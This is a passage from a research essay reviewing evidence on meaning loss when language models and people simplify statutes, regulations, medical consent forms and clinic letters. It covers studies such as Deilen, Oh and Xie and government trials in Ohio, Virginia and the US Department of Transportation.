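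*Evaluating Intralingual Machine Translation Quality* (Deilen, Hernández Garrido and colleagues, 2026) provides a much finer count, though for health texts rather than legal ones. It covers four sets of plain-language rewrites of 30 articles from the German health publisher Apotheken Umschau. GPT-4o produced one set, and three versions of SUMM AI, a commercial tool for simplifying German, produced the others. The company behind SUMM AI had trained two of these versions further on health texts. Five student assistants with training in this kind of rewriting compared all 120 rewrites with their sources.

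Deilen and colleagues found 2,852 errors of accuracy, an average of 24 per rewrite. Of these, 1,909 were mistranslations, where the rewrite misstates what the source says. (The paper also gives this figure as 1,596, but only 1,909 fits the total.) Another 743 were errors of completeness. The error rate is roughly twenty times Le's, but Deilen and colleagues worked on whole articles and marked far smaller faults. They did not rank errors by severity, so each counts equally. One rewrite turned "severe visual impairment" into "poor eyesight", which in a rule about disability benefits would seem to make anyone with glasses eligible. Another placed a joint at the end of the intestine, which is absurd but unlikely to mislead anybody.

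The ranking of the systems depends on whether errors are counted per thousand tokens of output or per article. GPT-4o did worst per thousand tokens, with 40.9 accuracy errors against 8.0 for the better of the two health versions of SUMM AI. But GPT-4o's rewrites were less than a quarter of the length of the originals. Multiplying the rates by the lengths gives about 18 accuracy errors per article for GPT-4o and 11 for the health version, which narrows the gap from fivefold to less than twofold and puts GPT-4o below the average of 24. Neither measure is right for a statute, because the rate per thousand tokens penalises a rewrite for being short, while the rate per article favours a model that says less, unless the annotators catch everything it left out.

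The annotators often could not agree on whether an omission was an error, because a plain-language rewrite is supposed to drop what its readers don't need. They also found it easy to overlook one missing item in a list within a sentence, which is how legal conditions are often written.

The two health versions of SUMM AI covered the beginnings of articles in more detail than the ends, where they summarised or dropped material with no clear pattern. The company told the researchers that its tools have no length limit, so the cause is unknown. This uneven coverage would be worse in a statute, which often puts its exceptions and penalties after the main rule. Deilen and colleagues also single out negation as a frequent source of errors, and advise editors to check every "not" in such rewrites against the source.

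Extra training on suitable examples helped with legal text too. In *Decode the Law*, Rabbani, Roy and colleagues (2026) built SIMPLE-LAW, a collection of more than 6,000 legal passages paired with simplified versions. They tested small open models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, either with examples in the prompt or after further training on the collection. The further-trained models did significantly better on both simplification quality and factual consistency.

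The evidence for that gain comes from four automatic scores. ROUGE, BERTScore and SARI measure how closely a rewrite resembles a reference version, and the fourth is meant to detect additions. None of them counts lost exceptions, so it remains unclear whether the further-trained models drop fewer exceptions. The result is a reason to prefer a specialised model if one is available, but its output still needs checking.

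Zimina-Poirot and colleagues examined individual examples of what current tools do to legal and official texts, rather than counting errors. One example shows a kind of error that a comparison of two texts can miss. Easy Reading, an EU-funded program for people with cognitive impairments, leaves the original page in place and offers definitions of hard words. On an official EU page, it gave a definition of "underlie" that did not fit the sentence. The binding words were all still there, but a reader who relied on the definition would misunderstand them.

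Zimina-Poirot and colleagues also ran a proposed EU directive through Legalese Decoder, a commercial simplifier, and judged the result clearer but possibly less precise. They conclude that these tools are good at rewording but poor at accounting for legal implications. They used a handful of examples and no fixed scoring method, so their conclusion is an informed opinion and can't establish how often the tools go wrong.

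### One word in Rule 56

Neither Le's nine types nor the German scheme covers modality, so neither study shows how often a model turns a duty into a recommendation. People certainly make this change, and the best-documented case is in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts.

Rule 56 lets a court decide a case by summary judgment, without a trial, when the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. For decades the rule provided that judgment "shall be rendered" in this situation. In 2007 the advisory committee restyled all the rules in plainer English. Its drafting conventions banned "shall", which lawyers use in several senses, and the committee replaced it with "should" in Rule 56.

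The committee described the changes as stylistic only. In its note on the 2007 version, it explained that judges already had some discretion to refuse summary judgment even without a factual dispute, and cited a 1948 Supreme Court decision. It used "should" to convey that judges would seldom exercise this discretion.

Three years later the committee restored "shall". In its note on the 2010 amendment, it explained that public comments had shown both "must" and "should" to be unsuitable. The case law was divided, since the Supreme Court had read the rule in 1986 as requiring judgment. Removing "shall" had therefore created an unacceptable risk of changing the legal standard.

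The difference between "must" and "should" matters to the parties. Suppose a company shows that the person suing it has no evidence on an essential point. If the judge must grant summary judgment, the company wins at once. If the judge merely should grant it, the company may have to pay for a trial or settle to avoid one.

The old word, "shall", left a disputed question open, and any clearer word would have answered it, so the problem did not come from carelessness by the 2007 drafters. Plain-language guides often advise replacing "shall", and the same choice arises each time a model following such a guide rewrites the word. A sensible rewrite would keep the ambiguity and add a note about it, although the result would be less plain.

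Rule 56 was one of more than eighty rules, so the episode doesn't provide a human error rate to compare with Le's figures. It does show how people can catch this kind of drift. The committee published the old and new wording with a note about the change, and lawyers could object. Someone who pastes a statute into a chatbot normally gets the new wording without a list of changes.

Hart and colleagues counted how often models and people used "should" and "must" in two large collections, one of narratives and one of answers to questions. Averaged over both collections, the models used "should" 4.6 times per 10,000 words and people used it 6.1 times. The models used "must" 3.4 times per 10,000 words and people used it 2.5 times. This evidence is indirect because the study did not test rewriting, but if those habits carried over, models would be unlikely to weaken "must" to "should" very often.

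### Governments that use models on their own rules

Governments have so far used AI mainly to find rules to cut. Ohio started in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, with a Deloitte tool that searches the state's administrative code for outdated and duplicate passages. According to Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024), the lieutenant governor's office credited the tool with removing 2.2 million words by the end of 2023. Jon Husted, who led the effort as lieutenant governor, is now a senator, and his office (Office of Senator Jon Husted, 2025) said the state was on its way to cutting 5 million of 17 million words. Husted has introduced a bill to bring a similar tool to federal regulations, under which experts in the agency that wrote a passage would decide whether to remove it.

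Rewording a passage carries different risks from deleting it, and Ohio's legislators seem to have considered both. The state requires agencies to reduce the number of restrictions in their rules, and an agency could appear to comply by swapping words. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's analysis of a budget bill, as passed by the state senate, describes a provision for agencies that missed their deadline. Under that provision, removing or replacing "shall", "must" or "require" does not count as eliminating a restriction unless the change also removes a requirement or prohibition. This is a legal test for drift in modality. Changing "shall" to "has to" would not count, while changing it to "may" would, because the duty disappears.

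Virginia went further in July 2025, when its governor ordered a trial of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, on the state's regulations. VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm in quest to cut 35% of state regulations* (2025) describes a three-month, $150,000 contract with Vulcan Technologies, a start-up whose agents look for possible changes, draft new wording, and compare each regulation with the statute behind it. Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025) gives the example of an agency that charges a $300 fine where the statute sets $200. Comparing the texts could reduce errors in the law by finding places where a regulation already departs from its statute.

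Reeve Bull, who directed the state office in charge of the trial, has since written in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* that the office also used AI to streamline regulations and official guidance. Models also extracted the key provisions from private technical standards, such as building codes, and recommended wording for the official regulations. Officials made the final decisions. If they adopted the recommended wording, it replaced the original text, and a condition lost in the extraction would no longer bind anyone.

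Bull gives no error rate for any of this. Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management reports in *ORM Achievements* that the state has cut or streamlined over 119,000 requirements and shortened its guidance by 11.9 million words, nearly half. Those totals measure volume, and AI was responsible for only part of them. According to the Royal Examiner, a spokesman for the governor said that AI had played no role in the first 25% cut. Cary Coglianese, who directs a research programme on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told VPM News that governments should test several models and keep checking their performance as the stakes rise.

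Federal plans involve more drafting than rewriting. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation intended to write regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an aviation rule. At a demonstration for staff, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. One employee recalled that the sample document looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would become law. The department's general counsel told a meeting that the department didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one: "We want good enough." The presenter expected staff to catch the errors. With no source text to compare a new rule with, they would have to check it against the statute and their own knowledge of the subject.

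No state or federal agency appears to have published a comparison of model-written rules with the text they replaced. A public university in Brazil has released results for its official notices, but these are mostly readability scores. In *Simplifying Administrative Texts for Plain Language using LLM*, Holanda, Magalhães and colleagues had eleven models rewrite ten notices from the Federal University of Ceará. The small model Phi-3 achieved the best average Flesch reading ease, ahead of two versions of Gemini 2.5, but the researchers found that seven of Phi-3's ten rewrites were unintelligible, repeated the prompt or contained several paragraphs in English. They did not report whether the other rewrites kept the right deadlines and conditions.

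The closest thing to an accuracy check on rewritten American rules is a test of how well models read the law. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) describes work with a US state that wanted to simplify its unemployment insurance law. Hariri and Ho wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, drawn from a comparison of state unemployment insurance laws that takes lawyers at the US Department of Labor about six months to update each time. They gave the questions to five models, mostly small, inexpensive ones from 2024, along with passages of state law found by a search program. The models were wrong about a third of the time, and the best combination of model and search program was right 71.6% of the time.

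In one error, Gemini 1.5 Flash reported a difference between federal and Colorado law that does not exist. Under both, a business can count as an employer if it employed someone on at least 20 days in a year, each in a different week. The model gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks. The Labor Department's own table also shortens the federal rule to "20 weeks". The department's lawyers understand the shorthand, but a shop owner who hires help every Saturday for five months might read it and wrongly conclude that one day a week doesn't count.

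Hariri and Ho also compared results by state using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model wrongly answers "yes" or misses a correct "yes". Arkansas had the highest average, at 0.81, and Virginia the lowest, at 0.52. The test covered one area of law and did not include Vulcan's system, which may well be much better. But the results suggest that a model's accuracy on one state's code is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another's, so Virginia would need to test its tool on its own rules.

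## Before-and-after reviews of medical consent forms

Hospitals have published more than governments about what happens when a language model rewrites their documents, and most of that work concerns surgical consent forms. In two studies, doctors assessed each form before and after the rewrite. Reviewers of 15 American forms found nothing wrong with the rewrites, but specialists who scored seven Korean forms rated the rewrites lower than the originals for their descriptions of risk.

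Part of the reason may be that the American forms did not deal with any particular operation, so they had fewer specific risks to lose. The American reviewers, who had also helped write the study, knew which version was the rewrite, but the Korean specialists did not.

### Fifteen American forms

Ali, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the literacy gap for surgical consents*, collected general surgical consent forms from 15 large teaching hospitals. In April 2023 they gave each form to GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt to convert the text to the average American reading level while keeping its content and meaning. The median length fell from 651 words to 483, and the median Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 13.9 to 8.9.

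Three physicians compared all 15 rewrites with their source texts and agreed that the content was comparable in every case. A lawyer who defends doctors against malpractice claims judged that both versions of every form met the same standard of legal sufficiency. Legal sufficiency is a weaker test than equal meaning, because a form can lose a useful detail and still satisfy the law.

Fifteen successes leave room for a fairly high failure rate. Let $p$ be the share of all such rewrites that contain a serious error. If the 15 forms were a random sample and the reviewers caught every serious error, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{15}$. That chance falls to 5% when

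$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 18%. Lowering it to 1% would require about 300 pairs without a failure.

Neither assumption is safe. The forms aren't a random sample, because they came from the authors' own hospitals and from hospitals that post theirs online. Reviewers also overlook errors, and if these reviewers caught only half of the serious ones, the bound would rise to 36%. Having three physicians read the same forms makes a missed error less likely but doesn't increase the sample size.

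GPT-4 changed "respiratory failure" to "losing ability to breathe", a debatable substitution that Ali and colleagues cite as an improvement. Respiratory failure means the lungs no longer keep oxygen or carbon dioxide in the blood at safe levels, and the patient may still be breathing. The new phrase is much easier to understand, but it describes something narrower and more frightening.

### The form that Rhode Island's patients sign

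Rohaid Ali and Fatima Mirza, who co-wrote that study, also helped put a rewritten consent form into use while training at Lifespan (now Brown University Health), Rhode Island's largest health system. According to Medicine@Brown (2024), Mirza and her coauthors gave ChatGPT consent forms with a very similar prompt, then consulted physicians, risk managers and malpractice lawyers. They concluded that the rewrites kept the content and averaged a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level. In autumn 2023, the whole system switched to a single surgical consent form at a sixth-grade level.

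There is a good case for a reading level that low. An estimated 54% of Americans read below a sixth-grade level, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Using ChatGPT to Facilitate Truly Informed Medical Consent* (2024), a summary of a talk by Mirza. If so, even the rewrites in Ali and colleagues' study would be too hard for most Americans.

The Rhode Island form was also cut to a third of its original length, according to the Brown Daily Herald's *How Rhode Island physicians are changing patient care using AI* (2025), whereas the median form in Ali and colleagues' study lost a quarter of its words. Shorter words and tighter sentences are unlikely to account for a cut of two-thirds, so some of the content was probably removed too. The new form replaces the old one, so if the rewrite left out a risk, patients will hear of it only if their surgeon mentions it.

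Physicians, risk managers and lawyers gave this form far more scrutiny than most rewrites get. In an abstract reprinted by The Living Library, Mirza and colleagues describe their paper as one health system's experience of using AI to make consent forms more readable. *Lifespan*, a customer story from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also presents the project as a way to make forms accessible to all patients. Nobody appears to have published a count of the errors reviewers found in ChatGPT's drafts. Another hospital would need that number to judge how much checking its own form requires.

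### Seven Korean forms for liver surgery

*Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on seven South Korean hospitals' official consent forms for liver resection, an operation to remove part of the liver. The researchers asked it to rewrite each form for a first-year middle-school student and retain all essential information. The average length fell from 1,487 words to 1,113, and the share of difficult words fell from 77% to 49%. Two Korean readability scores also improved.

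Seven specialists in liver resection scored the forms, with at least two scoring each one. They rated the risks, benefits, alternatives and overall impression on a scale adapted from an earlier study. A score of 0 means incorrect, 1 absent, 2 incomplete and 3 complete. The average for risks was already short of complete in the source texts, at 2.29, and fell to 1.92 in the rewrites. Overall impression fell from 2.21 to 1.71, while the scores for benefits (2.14 to 2.07) and alternatives (2.14 to 1.93) fell less.

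| Hospital | Reduction in characters | Risk score, source text | Risk score, rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2.50 | 1.85 | −0.65 |
| B | 16% | 2.15 | 1.85 | −0.30 |
| C | 27% | 2.85 | 2.50 | −0.35 |
| D | 26% | 2.85 | 1.80 | −1.05 |
| E | 8% | 1.70 | 1.50 | −0.20 |
| F | 31% | 2.15 | 1.80 | −0.35 |
| G | 26% | 1.85 | 2.15 | +0.30 |

The risk score fell at six of the seven hospitals, most of all at hospital D, and rose at hospital G. Shortening alone does not explain the pattern, because ChatGPT-4o cut the forms from D and G by the same proportion.

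Oh and colleagues tested the fall in two ways and got different answers about whether it was statistically significant. The first was a paired t-test, which takes the change at each hospital and compares the average change with how much the changes vary:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{-0.371}{0.413/\sqrt{7}} \approx -2.38$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average change, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the changes and $n$ is the number of forms. The published result is P = .06. If rewriting made no difference on average, a change at least this large in either direction would occur about 6 times in 100, slightly above the usual threshold of 5 for statistical significance.

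The second was a linear mixed-effects model, which works from the individual ratings instead of one average per form:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{rewrite} + u_{\text{hospital}} + v_{\text{evaluator}} + \varepsilon$$

The variable "rewrite" is 1 for a rewrite and 0 for a source text. The term $u$ accounts for hospitals whose forms were better or worse to begin with, $v$ accounts for strict and lenient evaluators, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the effect of rewriting, estimated at −0.371 (P = .01).

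The two analyses find exactly the same fall and differ only on how easily chance could have produced it. One good reason for a smaller P value is that allowing for strict evaluators removes some noise. Other reasons are less reassuring. The model, as Oh and colleagues describe it, assumes that rewriting has the same effect at every hospital, although the changes ranged from −1.05 to +0.30. They also used statsmodels, software that by default calculates P values for these models as if the sample were large. Doing the same with the paired test's statistic of −2.38 would by itself lower its P value from about .055 to .017.

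The paired test better predicts the effect on other hospitals' forms because it accounts for how much the effect varied between hospitals. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the scores in the table, runs from a fall of 0.75 to a rise of 0.01. ChatGPT-4o probably weakened the descriptions of risk, but seven forms are too few to show by how much.

The specialists may also have scored the rewrites lower for risk partly because they found them overly simplified and less professional. They were not told which forms came from ChatGPT, but they could probably guess when a liver surgery form was written in language for 13-year-olds.

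### What "omits risks" can mean

Oh and colleagues report in their abstract that the evaluators found no explicit omissions, but in their discussion they describe a lot of missing detail. Both can be true if "omission" means that a complication is missing from the list. In the form whose risk score fell the most, they found that ChatGPT-4o had generally kept the list but had often dropped the information that went with it. The entries for liver failure and ascites (a build-up of fluid in the abdomen) lost details about management and prevention. They also lost signs of severity, such as a high probability in certain conditions and knock-on effects like an electrolyte imbalance.

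This is a serious loss for a patient with one of those conditions, who still reads that liver failure can happen but no longer learns that it is more likely to happen to her. A reviewer who checked that each complication was listed would still approve the form.

Other forms omit the complication itself. Ryu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Readability and Quality*, compared seven forms from the American Society of Plastic Surgeons with forms written by ChatGPT-3.5. They call this a conversion, but they only asked ChatGPT to generate a patient-friendly consent form for each operation, without giving it the society's text. The society's forms averaged 5,257 words and ChatGPT's averaged 959.

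The paper includes sample passages on the risks of breast reconstruction with a tissue expander, a device that stretches the skin to make room for an implant. The society's passage warns patients not to have an MRI scan until a surgeon has removed the expander, because most expanders contain a magnet and the scanner could heat or dislodge the device. It also explains that reconstruction can't restore normal sensation to the breast. ChatGPT's passage mentions neither point. It does mention capsular contracture, in which scar tissue tightens around the implant, but leaves out the warning that the condition can come back after surgery to treat it.

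Ryu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT maintained accuracy. ChatGPT's forms had an average quality score of 73.6% and the society's had 64.8%, but the difference could be due to chance. Forms earn points on their scale for including types of content, such as a reason for the operation or a list of alternatives. A form gets the point for describing likelihood in words if it does so for any one risk, so a missing MRI warning does not lower the score. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether ChatGPT's forms left out critical complications.

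The short forms do have a reasonable purpose, since 5,257 words is a lot for a patient to read. Ryu and colleagues cite research that found people become less likely to finish a consent form once it passes 1,250 words. Many patients would never reach the society's MRI warning, which comes near the end of a long passage, after a paragraph on whether lint from surgical drapes might settle on the implant.

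A form can also list a complication and describe it properly but misstate how likely it is. In a 2024 study, Roberts and colleagues had ChatGPT and Google's Bard write consent letters for hypothetical patients considering cosmetic surgery. ChatGPT labelled every complication "rare", including wound infection, which follows 16% of breast reductions. The systematic review *Large language models and artificial intelligence for generating, simplifying, and enhancing outpatient clinic letters* (Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study.

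On the standard European scale for side effects, "rare" means fewer than 1 person in 1,000, and "very common" means at least 1 in 10. By calling infection "rare", ChatGPT understated the risk at least 160-fold on that scale. Few patients know the scale, but most would take "rare" to mean they needn't worry about infection.

Roberts and colleagues also measured how many of the recommended complications each letter covered. GPT-4's letters included 99% of those on the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' website but only 52% of those in the society's bundle of consent forms. Bard's figures were 52% and 30%. A claim that a model "covers the risks" therefore means little unless it specifies the checklist. Coverage scores of this kind also would not have detected the word "rare".

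### Consent text with no source form

Many studies, like Ryu's, have a model write new consent text instead of rewriting an existing form. These studies can't measure meaning drift, but some compare models with doctors, which the reviews of rewritten forms do not.

The most careful of these comparisons is *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It covered 70 patients at a Beijing hospital who had started targeted therapies, drugs that act on specific parts of the immune system. DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote the main consent content for each patient from the medical record. Three rheumatologists then scored the model's text and the text each patient's own physician had written, without knowing which was which.

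DeepSeek's texts had a median score of 60, against 50 for the physicians' texts, and scored higher on risks (15 against 11), benefits (15 against 12) and alternatives (5 against 1). The physicians' template had a part for alternatives, so their low score on alternatives suggests that many of them wrote very little there.

Separately, two other physicians checked every statement against the patient's record, and a third settled their disagreements.

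| Texts with at least one error of this type | DeepSeek-V4-pro | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | 19 of 70 (27.1%) | 0 of 70 |
| Omission | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 14 of 70 (20.0%) |
| Inaccuracy | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |

Only the difference in unsupported statements was statistically significant. Most of these statements were plausible medical inferences that DeepSeek presented as facts about the patient. A hypothetical example is a statement that an earlier drug failed, when the record shows only that the patient stopped taking it. This could make the new treatment seem more necessary than it is, and the patient may be the only person who can spot the mistake.

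The rheumatologists who scored the texts barely noticed these errors, which only the statement-by-statement check revealed. They had the patients' records and scored fidelity to the source information as one of their criteria, but the median fidelity score was 4 for both groups, and the small difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ali and colleagues' reviewers judged each form as a whole, so they could have missed such errors too.

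DeepSeek's texts were also harder to read than the physicians', scoring 7.87 on an eight-point scale against 7.10. Both scores are at or above senior secondary school level.

A model can follow its source and still leave out something that patients need. Shi (2025), in *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, had the open model Mistral 8x22B write the opening summary of consent forms for four research studies, using each study's protocol (its full written plan). One summary left out the common discomforts of a COVID-19 test. The protocol did not mention them, and the writer of the human version had evidently added them from general knowledge. Another summary left out some of the procedures, probably because the protocol described them at length and in poor order.

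Shi found no significant difference in accuracy or completeness between the model's summaries and the human ones. With four protocols and two reviewers for each, only a very large difference would have been significant. The eight reviewers were also coauthors of the paper.

In *InformGen*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a much larger sample of 900 clinical trials, most of them for cancer. Their system, also called InformGen, extracts the schedule of tests and the risks of each procedure from the protocol before drafting the consent form. They compared it with a simpler GPT-4o set-up that searched the protocol for relevant passages and wrote from those.

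The evaluation of InformGen measured compliance with 18 rules based on guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, and accuracy on up to five key facts per section, taken from the human-written consent form for the same trial. InformGen followed nearly 100% of the rules, while the simpler set-up followed 73% to 75% in the section on risks. On key facts about risks and procedures, InformGen scored over 85%. On a subset of 100 trials that both people and GPT-4o checked, the gap was widest for procedures, where InformGen scored 75% and the simpler set-up 30%.

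Reviewers who check consent forms against a checklist can miss factual errors, because a form can meet a requirement to state how long participation lasts and still give the wrong number of months. When people corrected the extracted tables before InformGen wrote the text, accuracy rose to about 90% in a test on 20 trials. Correcting the tables takes much less work than proofreading a form against a protocol of 50 to 100 pages.

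Other studies of generated forms report good scores but tested less. Ali and colleagues had GPT-4 write forms for five specific operations. Three of the authors gave all five forms 20 out of 20 on a published checklist, and surgeons who specialised in the operations, also authors, asked for no changes. *Quality of Conventional versus Artificial Intelligence Oral Surgery Consent Forms* (Gaessler, Remschmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared 77 forms written by four chatbots with 136 forms from the web. The chatbots' forms had a median quality score of 32.5 out of 55, against 27.5 for the web forms, and were less than half as long. They explained alternatives better but gave patients worse instructions for before and after surgery. The comparison is generous to the chatbots because forms found through a web search may not be good ones.

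### How many studies measured accuracy

In *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026) searched the research up to early 2025 and found ten studies of consent documents produced by language models. Their overview lists accuracy as an outcome in eight of the studies and readability alone in the other two. Their text gives the figure for accuracy as 7 out of 9, which doesn't match the overview. The ten studies don't include those by Ali and colleagues or Oh and colleagues.

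Eight out of ten is better than the field's reputation suggests, but "accuracy" in these studies usually means an overall rating by experts. Some studies used a scale of 0 to 3 or 1 to 5, and others used DISCERN, a questionnaire about the quality of treatment information. Xie and colleagues' results show how much such a rating can miss. One of the eight studies compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and found that GPT-4 did better, but it doesn't show how either compares with a human-written form.

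Some of the review's entries also seem to be wrong. For a 2023 study of six operations by Decker and colleagues, it gives the surgeons' documents an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's 1.6. But Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* that ChatGPT's descriptions were more complete and accurate than the surgeons', and Oh and colleagues describe the study in the same way. The entry for a leaflet on hand surgery gives the original 71 points out of 80 and the AI version 62, but the text of the review describes a 15% improvement by the AI. Someone has probably swapped the columns in both cases.

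A third entry errs in the models' favour. For a study of eyelid surgery, Dababneh and colleagues record no statistical difference between the original document, which scored 5, and ChatGPT's, which scored 3.9. *Large language models in patient education*, a scoping review from 2024, reports that plastic surgeons rated ChatGPT's documents below the originals for accuracy and informativeness.

Research on clinic letters, which doctors send to patients after an appointment, has the same weaknesses. Sheldon and colleagues found seven studies and report that six measured whether the information survived, with results from 10% to 100%. They rate this evidence as very low certainty. Only two of the studies used real letters. In one, reviewers found that ChatGPT had kept every key detail in 23 letters. By the calculation used for the 15 consent forms, the failure rate could still be up to about 12%.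 In the other, ChatGPT kept the content of 70 letters from hand clinics but added emotional touches that the doctors had not written.

A few researchers have made useful comparisons without checking the content in detail. Lorini, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of ChatGPT in simplifying and improving informed consent forms*, asked staff at an Italian vaccination service to rate the standard form, ChatGPT's rewrite of it, and a form ChatGPT generated from scratch. This is a sensible way to separate rewriting from generating, and few other studies do it. But a completeness rating doesn't show what is missing.

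Koliou and colleagues found that direct evidence on AI and surgical consent consists of simulations and document analyses. None of the studies they cite from plastic, oral and general surgery showed that patients understood more or were safer. *Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists omission, hallucination and demographic bias among the main ways models fail at this work.

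Better prompts might prevent some omissions. Ali and colleagues, like Oh and colleagues, told their models only in general terms to keep the content. Koliou and colleagues suggest, as an untested example, telling the model to keep every material risk, benefit and alternative, preserve every number and the period it applies to, and point out missing information instead of inventing it. Briva-Iglesias and Peñuelas Gil (2025) compared a simple prompt with a more complex one on 100 cancer-related consent forms, far more than Ali or Oh and their colleagues used. They evaluated the rewrites with three readability scores, so their results can't show which prompt kept more of the risks.

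## Experiments with readers

The liver specialists who scored the Korean consent forms could tell that the descriptions of risk had become less thorough because they knew what should be there. Patients and policyholders usually have only the text itself. In experiments with such readers, simpler text improved understanding and recall, though often only slightly. None of these experiments asked readers to identify what a rewrite had lost, but a few of the results offer indirect evidence about whether they could.

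### Plain contracts written by people

*Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) reports the best-known experiments on plain contracts, which did not involve AI. Participants received contract excerpts with and without the typical features of legal writing. According to the abstract on beSpacific, there were two experiments with 184 participants in total.

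Long definitions in the middle of a sentence did the most harm. In an example from Gibson's department, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, a severance pay clause stops mid-sentence to define "Total Payments" before stating that the pay is reduced if excise tax would apply. The plainer version states the rule first and then gives the definition. People also did better with common words such as "landlord" and "tenant" than with rare ones such as "lessor" and "lessee". Passive verbs and unusual capitals made no difference.

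This suggests that a cautious way to simplify a binding text is to move the definitions, replace the rarest words and change nothing else. Even those two edits need care, because similar ones garbled the repairs clause in the lease that Garimella and colleagues tested.

The three researchers later gave the same tasks to 105 US attorneys, a figure from Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* gives the recall results. Lawyers remembered about 45% of the legalese and over 50% of the plain English. Non-lawyers had remembered about 38% of the legalese and 45% to 50% of the plain English, so they remembered roughly as much of the plain English as lawyers did of the legalese. Non-lawyers still forgot at least half of the plain version, and what they forgot could include a deadline or an exception.

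A second group of more than 100 attorneys rated the plain contracts as better written, more acceptable to clients and just as enforceable. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, the contract-drafting specialist Ken Adams objects that asking about enforceability was pointless, because two excerpts that mean the same thing are equally enforceable whatever lawyers think. Judging from the one pair he had seen, he also suspects that the excerpts avoided phrases lawyers fight over, such as "consequential damages" and "indemnify and hold harmless". Plain versions of those phrases would arguably have changed the meaning and spoiled the comparison.

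Adams's objection limits what the experiments can show about AI. They measure what readers gain from a rewrite that loses none of the original meaning, but a model's rewrite may lose some.

Some lawyers prefer the old wording because courts have already interpreted it. The law professor Jeremy Telman told Scientific American that changing it means "rolling the dice" on how a court will read the new version. Martínez replied that wording that left no room for dispute might never have ended up in court. That reply is weak because one ruling can settle what a phrase means for everyone who uses it later.

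### Three lengths of consent form

A simpler text can also be too short. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of three forms for the same stroke-prevention trial. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used the long form with real patients. The researchers wrote the medium form by cutting repetition, simplifying the language and putting the risks in tables, and a health-literacy firm edited it further. They based the short form on a summary template from the US Food and Drug Administration.

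Everyone then answered the same 14 comprehension questions without being able to look back at the form.

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Correctly named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
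| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Wanted more information on study procedures | 2.9% | 9.3% | 14.5% |

Readers understood the medium form better than the other two, while the difference between the long and short forms could be due to chance. The medium and short forms had almost the same reading grade, yet their comprehension scores were ten points apart, so a readability score would not have predicted which one worked better. The short form may have left out some answers or mentioned them too briefly for readers to remember, but we can't tell which from an average score.

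The participants were healthy people imagining they might join a trial, and real patients might read more closely. Emanuel and colleagues also report that the medium form did not improve comprehension among less-educated and minority participants, although it did them no harm. That is disappointing, because plain language is partly meant for people who struggle with the standard form.

### Text simplified by AI

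The largest experiment with AI-generated text comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested 4,563 people on 31 short texts about law, finance, medicine and other subjects, excluding anyone with a background in the subject. Some participants read the original and others read a version simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that Google has since replaced.

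When people could still see the text, they answered 44.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with the originals and 48.2% with the simplified versions. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles but only 3.5 for law. When people could not look back, scores fell for both versions, but the overall gain stayed at about four points.

Google's system was meant to lose as little information as possible, but its scoring allowed some loss. The researchers refined the prompt over 824 rounds, using one model to score readability from 1 to 10 and another to score errors, which they subtracted from the readability score. Each claim that was missing entirely lowered the result by 0.2 points, and each invented falsehood lowered it by 0.4, so one extra point of readability could make up for five missing claims. That may be acceptable in a science article, but in an insurance policy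 any one of those claims could be the limit on coverage.

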